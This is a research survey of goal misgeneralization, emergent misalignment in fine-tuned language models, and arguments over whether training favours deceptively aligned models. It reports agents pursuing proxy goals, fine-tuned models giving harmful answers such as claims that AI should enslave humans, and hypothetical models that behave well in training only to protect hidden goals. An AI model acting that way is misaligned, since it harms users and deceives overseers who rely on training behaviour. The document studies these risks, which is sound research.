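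*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose failures show the difference between losing a skill and using it for the wrong goal. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, a partner often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner expertly around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe the penalties. The reward had been correct throughout training, and nobody had designed the agent to fail this way.

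Langosco and colleagues define what an agent "appears to pursue" by comparing two explanations of its path, one in which it was trying to maximize some reward and one in which it was following fixed rules with no goal. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that had memorized a route and got stuck. The method requires a prior over possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers models trained without rewards. It requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but not to represent a goal internally.

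### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level. When they later placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

An agent can still pick up some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right collected 59.13% of the moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

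Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it 55% of the time in passing, it misses 45% of the reward in that 2% of levels, or 0.9% of the total reward. That difference was enough to change which goal the agent learned.

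The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall instead of to the right. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 trials. However, their training method also produces a critic, which estimates future reward, and the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. From the same levels, two parts of one system had learned different proxy goals, which are goals that coincided with the intended one in training.

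Language models can make similar mistakes. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by their position.

### An argument from cheap goals

Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that the concept of goal misgeneralization can't tell us in advance which goal a model will learn. It tells us only that more than one is possible. The efficiency hypothesis suggests a prediction, which we can set out as an argument:

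1. Several goals earn the same reward in training, or nearly the same.
2. Training tends to produce the goal that is cheapest for the network.
3. The intended goal often costs more than one of its rivals.

Together, these premises imply that training will often produce an unintended goal, even if every reward is correct.

The researchers set up the CoinRun experiment to satisfy the first premise. Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that most published examples were also set up this way, and so don't show how common the problem is. But they give a general reason to expect it: many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. An assistant with the goal "book a restaurant" would have earned the same approval then as one with the goal "arrange what the user wants", but not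 during a lockdown.

However, the 2% result suggests that a little variety in training can be enough to separate two goals, though it is hard to know what to vary before the model encounters the change.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues try to automate this search in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall well short of the best possible result for the true goal.

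Ordinary training maximizes the average return, or total reward, over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, a policy within ε of the best average return in training can still pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment. The theorem does not address inductive bias, so it does not show that training will find such a policy.

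Their alternative uses regret, which is the shortfall from the best return the agent could have achieved in a level:

regret = best possible return in the level − return of the policy in the level

A second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to minimize the maximum regret.

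Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. When the agent can see which level it is in, this follows because an ideal policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in its worst level, so its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε. The theorem assumes that training has access to distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct in them, and that the adversary is perfect, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if the adversary is imperfect.

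They tested the idea in three grid worlds, where they controlled the share of distinguishing levels. To avoid goal misgeneralization, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed the following shares.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner of a maze | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests, with reward for opening chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

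The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly with a share of 1%. The best method combined an adversary that could edit levels with an exact calculation of the best possible return. It remained robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

That exact calculation relied on algorithms written specifically for these grid worlds. Without them, the adversary had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. The estimates were misleading with keys and chests, because distinguishing levels had few chests and the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The regret-based methods could also fail when distinguishing levels were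 too rare for the adversary to find. When the original mix contained none, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them.

Minimax regret changes the training levels until the proxy no longer earns as much reward as the intended goal, so the first premise no longer holds. It doesn't make the intended goal any more efficient for the network to represent.

### A maze agent with mixed goals

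There is good evidence that training image classifiers favors features that are easy to compute. Whether the same idea applies to goals is less clear, partly because an agent may not learn a single goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. On one view, inductive bias only breaks ties. Training first narrows the candidates to policies that earn the maximum reward, then selects the most efficient of them. "Go to the cheese" is then a candidate, but "go to the corner" is not, because the cheese was often elsewhere in the region. We might therefore expect the agent to go to the cheese wherever it is.

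Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted 82.4% of its choices from three distances, two of which measured how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. The straight-line distance still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby drew the agent towards it.

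They also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of internal values) tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a location they chose by raising just one of 32,768 values. The network had therefore learned to track the cheese but used this information only in some mazes.

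Bias might still only break ties if a mixed policy, such as "head for the corner, then go to any cheese nearby", also earned full reward in training. It may do so, but then the candidates include every mixture of goals, and it no longer makes much sense to ask which one goal training will select. There is also some evidence that agents can learn a simple proxy even when it fits imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese appeared in training, and agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This looks more like a trade-off between reward and complexity, as in the two-part code or the learning-coefficient formula, than like a rule for breaking exact ties.

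### Measuring what a goal costs

To test whether training favors goals that take little network capacity, we need to measure how much capacity each goal takes. The length of a goal's description in words is a poor guide. "Win at chess" is a short instruction, but a policy that carries it out is very complicated, and a network has to represent the policy whether or not it also represents the goal.

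In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. They then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally simple in English, so the wording gives us no reason to expect the agent to follow color rather than shape.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy might be easier to learn than the intended goal because it depends on simpler features or gives the agent more frequent feedback. They think more frequent feedback may explain why one of their agents, trained where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys long after it had enough to open every chest. Feedback affects how many training steps or examples it takes to learn a goal, but not necessarily the parameter volume or weight norm of the final policy, so different measures of efficiency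 could favor different goals.

Even for image classifiers, simplicity is hard to measure in large models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. The researchers smoothed one model's activation functions in steps, which should strengthen its simplicity bias. The measure that Teney and colleagues used, based on how much outputs vary along lines between images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A new measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. With only the older measure, we might conclude that the smoothing had made no difference.

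The argument can become circular without an independent measure of how easy each goal is to learn. Langosco and colleagues say that "move right" appears to be easier to learn than "move to the coin", but they did not measure the difficulty of each goal separately. Adapting the method of Marty and colleagues, we could train one agent on each goal alone, compare how much experience the agents need, and use the result to predict what an agent will learn when both goals earn the same reward.

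### Simplified versions of human values

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) gives a reason to think the intended goal often requires many effective parameters. Following human values may require a model to represent many particular rules, exceptions and subtle moral distinctions. A rough heuristic could agree with those values on most training examples and need far fewer effective parameters.

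Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues combine this with the learning-coefficient trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With limited data, training might therefore produce a simplified version of the intended values, even if the data were flawless and perfectly aligned behavior had the lowest possible loss. With enough data, training would favor the accurate solution, but nobody knows how much data that would take for human values. They add that shrinking a finished model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because shrinking usually trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

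Their argument rests on theory, not on an experiment with values, and the theory describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. They cite a study by Carroll and coauthors in which small Transformers behaved roughly as the theory would suggest, approaching a simple solution before settling on a more complex one. In that study, however, the simple solution generalized and the complex one memorized.

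The intended solution can also be the simpler one in other settings. In Marty and colleagues' watermark experiments, the reliable feature, shape, was simpler than the competing feature, so simplicity bias kept models relying on shape until the training set became large. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias tended to do better on images from unfamiliar sources, although they were less robust to images deliberately altered to fool them.

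How easy a goal is to learn also depends on what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on broad data, makes complex features easier to learn later. A language model's pretraining data includes a lot of text about human values, so a goal that refers to those values might need little further description. But pretraining could also make undesirable goals easier to learn, which may be relevant to emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task leads it to misbehave much more broadly.

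## Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuned language models

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on harmful answers about one subject starts to give harmful answers about others. This allows a fairly direct test of the efficiency hypothesis. The same model can also learn to give harmful answers only on that subject, so expressivity doesn't explain why it usually learns the broader behavior. Researchers have trained both solutions and compared their efficiency.

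### Harmful answers on unrelated subjects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave them about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

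The same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the intent the answers imply.

Plain text can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

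Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, the training data here are harmful to begin with, and the surprise is how far the harmful behavior spreads beyond that data.

### Training the narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get the bad medical advice without the general misalignment, they tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5%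 of the time.

They had more success when they penalized changes in behavior directly. They generated questions and answers on other subjects, similar in structure to the medical ones, and trained the model to minimize

loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities differ from the original model's. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

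A weaker penalty could produce a model that only looked narrow. Its rate of general misalignment was also 0%, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes made by fine-tuning. The model had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept its effect too weak to show. The comparisons below use solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

The researchers trained a narrow and a general version of three kinds of change, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model:

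- A steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at that layer.
- A rank-1 LoRA adapter. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.
- A rank-32 LoRA adapter, which has 32 times as many adjustable numbers.

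Even the steering vector had a narrow version. It adds the same numbers for every question, so those numbers must affect the later layers differently when the subject is medical.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues call a solution efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small parameter norm. This is close to the circuit efficiency used to explain grokking, but here the norm covers only the parameters that fine-tuning adds, so using what the model learned earlier does not increase it.

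To measure efficiency, the researchers multiplied each trained steering vector or adapter by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best norm, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the general solution of the same kind.

Stability is how well a solution keeps its low loss when noise disturbs it. If x is the trained vector or matrix and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

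x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε = 0.6, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y is as large as x, the norm stays the same, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level, for all three kinds of change. A solution that tolerates noise has more parameter settings around it that work almost as well. Stability is therefore related to parameter volume, although this test covers only the neighborhood of one solution.

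The researchers also removed the KL penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the adapters turned into the general solution, so gradient descent could get from the narrow solution to the general one without climbing over a barrier in the loss. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow, which is less surprising because the penalty pushes strongly in that direction.

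These results support the efficiency hypothesis, but they don't show that efficiency decides between solutions that fit the training data equally well. The general solution also fit the data better, so minimizing the training loss alone would favor it. The penalty had made the narrow solution serve two purposes, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason it fit worse, because training didn't improve the fit while keeping the solution narrow once the penalty was removed.

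Oddly, a model does better on medical examples by misbehaving everywhere. One hypothesis is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and its loss is much higher when it gets this wrong. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9 when it is misbehaving and 0.01 when it isn't. A generally misaligned model then has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats per answer. If a narrow model fails to recognize one medical question in 100, its average loss is 0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.150, which is over 40% higher. However, language models are good at recognizing medical questions, so such mistakes may be too rare to explain the difference.

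The preferred solution may also depend on the number of examples. When the researchers trained repeatedly on very few examples (about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one), the result could be narrow. This would make sense if storing a few answers takes less change than altering general behavior, as with memorization below the critical dataset size in grokking. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

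### What pretraining makes cheap

A randomly initialized network would have to build a concept of harmful advice from the fine-tuning examples. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text in which bad advice, cruelty and crime come from the same kinds of speaker. If it already has an internal direction for bad behavior in general, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that direction, while limiting the behavior to medicine requires an additional condition.

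Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out how this kind of reuse happens in a very simple model. Their diagonal linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each input's coefficient comes from products of two weights. They prove that among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning data, gradient descent in very small steps finds those that minimize a certain penalty. In one limit, this penalty is

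(new coefficient)² / |pretrained coefficient|, summed over all inputs

An input that mattered a lot in pretraining is therefore cheap to use again.

For example, suppose two inputs are always equal in the fine-tuning data, so any coefficients that sum to 1 fit the data. If their pretrained coefficients were 4 and 0.04, the penalty is smallest when the new ones are about 0.99 and 0.01. The network then relies almost entirely on the first input, though either input would fit the fine-tuning data equally well. If the penalty ignored pretraining and were just the sum of the squared coefficients, both coefficients would be 0.5. In a data set of only medical questions, "give bad advice" and "give bad medical advice" are similarly hard to tell apart.

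Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Anguita and colleagues identify four regimes, which depend on the size of the initial weights and on how that size is divided between the layers:

| Regime | Favors pretrained features | Favors using few features |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | No | Yes |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Yes | No |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | No | No |
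| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Partly | Partly |

They also prove that no choice of initial weights gives both preferences at full strength. To test the theory on a larger network, they pretrained an image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. Larger initial weights led to worse results after fine-tuning, as they had predicted.

Applying the theory to emergent misalignment is an inference, because Anguita and colleagues reset the last layer before fine-tuning and make the output start at zero, whereas a chatbot starts fine-tuning with all its earlier behavior. The theory shows how pretraining can make one of two equally good solutions more efficient. Whether general misalignment is the more efficient solution depends on what language models have learned.

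Soligo and colleagues have some evidence that the general solution uses a direction with unusually strong effects on the model. For a given norm, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. It also changed the model's answers to medical questions about twice as much, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model. But they acknowledge that a direction's significance is still poorly defined, that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they ran no pretraining experiments. They also haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize before training.

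Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, the differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, or subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

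Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses something the model already has. It is weaker evidence about the relative efficiency of the narrow and general solutions, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. Nadaf also examined an instruction-trained model, so the subspace may not come from pretraining. But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had only been pretrained, and it too became misaligned, which makes pretraining a more likely source. However, they had to ask their questions inside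 a coding template, where insecure code and misaligned answers are sometimes hard to tell apart.

### Looking for a narrow solution with other schedules

Fine-tuning might find a narrow solution without a penalty if it took a different path. To test this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might move a model from one minimum of the loss to another.

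They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other subjects. With 24 questions, the largest difference in alignment within such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. This gap shrank steadily as they added questions, so most of it was probably sampling noise. They found no run that fit the data as well as the others and was substantially better aligned.

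This agrees with the efficiency measurements. If narrow solutions fit worse, a search for narrow solutions that fit equally well should fail. But the search covered only one model, one data set and LoRA adapters. It also left the loss function unchanged, whereas the KL penalty worked by changing it. The schedule experiment therefore shows that the general solution is hard to avoid by changing the schedule, but it doesn't measure how efficient either solution is.

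Other results from the same work suggest that the original model influences which questions the harm appears on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. A model changes most on prompts that it already represents as similar to the training prompts, and the change shrinks as that similarity decreases.

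They measured each test prompt's distance from the training data as the angle between the original model's internal activity on that prompt and its average activity on the training prompts. They then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 prompts for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

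These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. The type of question may also explain part of the correlations, because open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer and, for three of the four data sets, tended to lie closer to the training data. Insecure code showed no strong link of this kind.

Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, or the insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. A model that had simply become "generally evil" shouldn't depend so much on the format of its training examples. The fine-tuned models also behaved differently from models that were only prompted to be evil, for which the average correlation with distance was only −0.08.

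Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different data sets converge on nearly the same general solution, a misalignment direction whose removal makes the models behave well again. Li and colleagues confirmed the similarity for data sets in an advice format, but their result for insecure code is the most direct conflict with this finding. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

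They also removed each direction from the version of that model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code version's direction raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues did not compare the norm or loss of narrow and general solutions, so their results don't contradict the efficiency measurements. The results suggest that "general" is a matter of degree. After training on medical advice, the most efficient change may be to give bad answers to most questions that ask for advice, a category much broader than medicine but narrower than all questions. If so, distance and efficiency could be parts of one explanation, since a change that affects answers to medical questions would need an extra mechanism to keep answers to similar questions unchanged. Nobody has yet tested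 whether distance predicts how inefficient a narrow solution is.

### How robust is the effect?

Several other studies from 2026 examine how reliably the effect occurs and how well researchers can measure it. Their results affect how much efficiency needs to explain, but they provide little evidence about which solution is more efficient.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and safe financial advice, and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after realigning it. The length difference had therefore distorted their conclusions about recovery. It doesn't explain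 the original misalignment, which appeared before the model saw any safe answers.

The measured rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions and the scoring. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a pre-registered set of 48, as Nadaf points out. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers, depending on which language model judged them and how borderline scores were treated.

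Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless data. After it was trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 40% after training on bad medical advice is far higher, but a rate of 5% could come from almost any unusual training data. This affects some of the contrasts above. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The control that Betley and colleagues relied on did not replicate in these runs, though the rates may be too low to show a real difference.

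The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets each. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data, and scored each change as

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model deceived 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, its score for deception is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its score may reflect lost skill. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run.

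The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the way the researchers fine-tuned it. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model combines information from different words with a mechanism that their adapters did not modify. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited what fine-tuning could change. If so, how efficiently fine-tuning can produce general misalignment depends on which weights the adapter can reach as well as on what the model learned in pretraining. Repeating the efficiency and stability measurements on resistant models would help separate these causes. If efficiency explains why other models generalize broadly, the general solution should have a smaller advantage over the narrow one in resistant models.

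## Does training favour deceptive models?

Emergent misalignment is easy to notice because the fine-tuned models openly give harmful answers. A deceptively aligned model would be harder to detect because it would behave well in training to protect a goal its designers didn't intend. An honest model would behave the same way in training, so reward alone can't separate the two, and which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Researchers have argued for both outcomes, mostly on theoretical grounds, and their conclusions depend heavily on which resource they expect trained models to use sparingly.

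### Models that behave well in training

*Deceptive Alignment* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how a deceptive model could arise. Suppose a model understands the training objective and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It then has a reason to score well even if it doesn't share the objective.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three requirements for training to produce a deceptive model. The model must know that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current episode (roughly the period over which training rewards its actions), and expect that scoring well now will bring more power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training would produce such a model, assuming that the model was somewhat more capable than a human, understood its situation and pursued goals coherently. Belrose and Pope (2024),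 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that future systems will become deceptive without anyone intending it at 0.1% or less.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares deceptive models with two kinds of aligned model, and Carlsmith adds models whose goal is reward itself.

| Type | What it ultimately wants | Why it behaves well in training |
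|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The intended goal, which is built into its weights | Good behavior achieves its goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever a certain source specifies, such as its instructions | The source specifies good behavior |
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in the current episode | Good behavior earns reward |
| Deceptively aligned | Some other long-term goal | Good behavior protects its goal |

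A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to a description of the goal instead of the goal itself. Hubinger compares it to a duckling, which finds its mother by following the first thing it sees instead of using a built-in picture of her. This rule fails if a human raises the duckling.

Hubinger assumes training is so varied that only a model that fully understands the intended goal can do well. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to expose agents that just ran to the right. Similar tests wouldn't expose an ideal deceptive model, because it would go for the coin whenever it believed it was in training.

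### The simplicity argument

For this argument, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, which holds its knowledge, an optimization procedure, which finds actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Every model that does well in demanding training needs about the same world model and optimization procedure, so description lengths differ mainly in the goal.
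2. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify a pointer that is right in every training situation.
3. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one.
4. Training favors models with short descriptions.

If the intended goal is complicated enough, the deceptive model has the shortest description. Hubinger considers this argument weaker for simple objectives, such as predicting the next word in a text.

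One could object to the first premise that a deceptive model needs extra machinery to plan its deception. Hubinger answers that the planning happens while the model runs and doesn't have to be stored in the weights. A general-purpose planner with a long-term goal can work out that it should behave well, just as it works out any other plan. Carlsmith replies that this assumes a clean separation between goal and planner. If a network's goals are a tangle of habits and rules of thumb, strategic planning may need parameters of its own. The maze agent with mixed goals suggests that such tangles do occur.

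The second premise may overstate the cost of the intended goal. A deceptive model also has to understand that goal, since it has to know what training rewards. The only extra cost for an aligned model is to use this knowledge as its goal. Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of the saving:

- Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total, even if the model has to store it a second time as a goal.
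- If the model only has to point to a concept it already has, the cost is far lower. Labels of 50 bits are enough to distinguish 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive model with the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion.

How much a deceptive model benefits from being simpler depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small, which is true if simplicity matters because it frees capacity for other uses. But if every extra bit halves a model's prior probability, a 50-bit advantage makes the deceptive model 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times more likely a priori.

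The fourth premise also may not hold for the relevant kind of description. Hubinger measures description length by the length of a program that does what the network does. Parity has a very short program, yet it occupies a tiny share of some networks' parameter space, so a short program for a deceptive model wouldn't guarantee that training favours it.

The argument also implies, oddly, that strong selection for the simplest long-term goal might give a model a goal unrelated to its training tasks. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. The agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments instead learned goals closely connected to their training, such as going to the coin's usual location. Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for deception, because a model couldn't protect its goal by behaving well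 if training kept replacing that goal with simpler ones.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out a related argument that doesn't mention simplicity:

1. Non-deceptive models need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. Deceptive models can earn high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. Among the models that earn high reward, there are therefore more deceptive ones.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a deceptive model.

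The second premise holds only if deception is a good strategy for most long-term goals. Carlsmith doubts this because training might keep changing the model's goal anyway, the model might have little chance of gaining power, or its goal might be too modest to justify the effort. Belrose and Pope also question whether there are separate goals to count. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is just a convenient summary of the resulting behavior.

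They mainly object to the fourth premise. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have memorized the examples and failed on new ones, but it generalized.

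Networks generalise well even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks scored below 53% on held-out data in a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary gradient descent found a nearby solution that scored 98.5%.

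Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat the four types in the table as equally likely, deception has a probability of 25%. If we treat individual goals as equally likely and there are 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every non-deceptive goal, deception is almost certain.

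In comments on the essay, Hubinger and others replied that a valid counting argument weights each possibility by its prior probability. Functions that memorize far outnumber general rules, but each has a much smaller share of parameter space, so a weighted count can correctly predict that networks generalize. Deceptive models might not have this disadvantage. A network that memorizes has to store many separate answers, while a deceptive model could derive all its good behavior from one goal and a general ability to plan.

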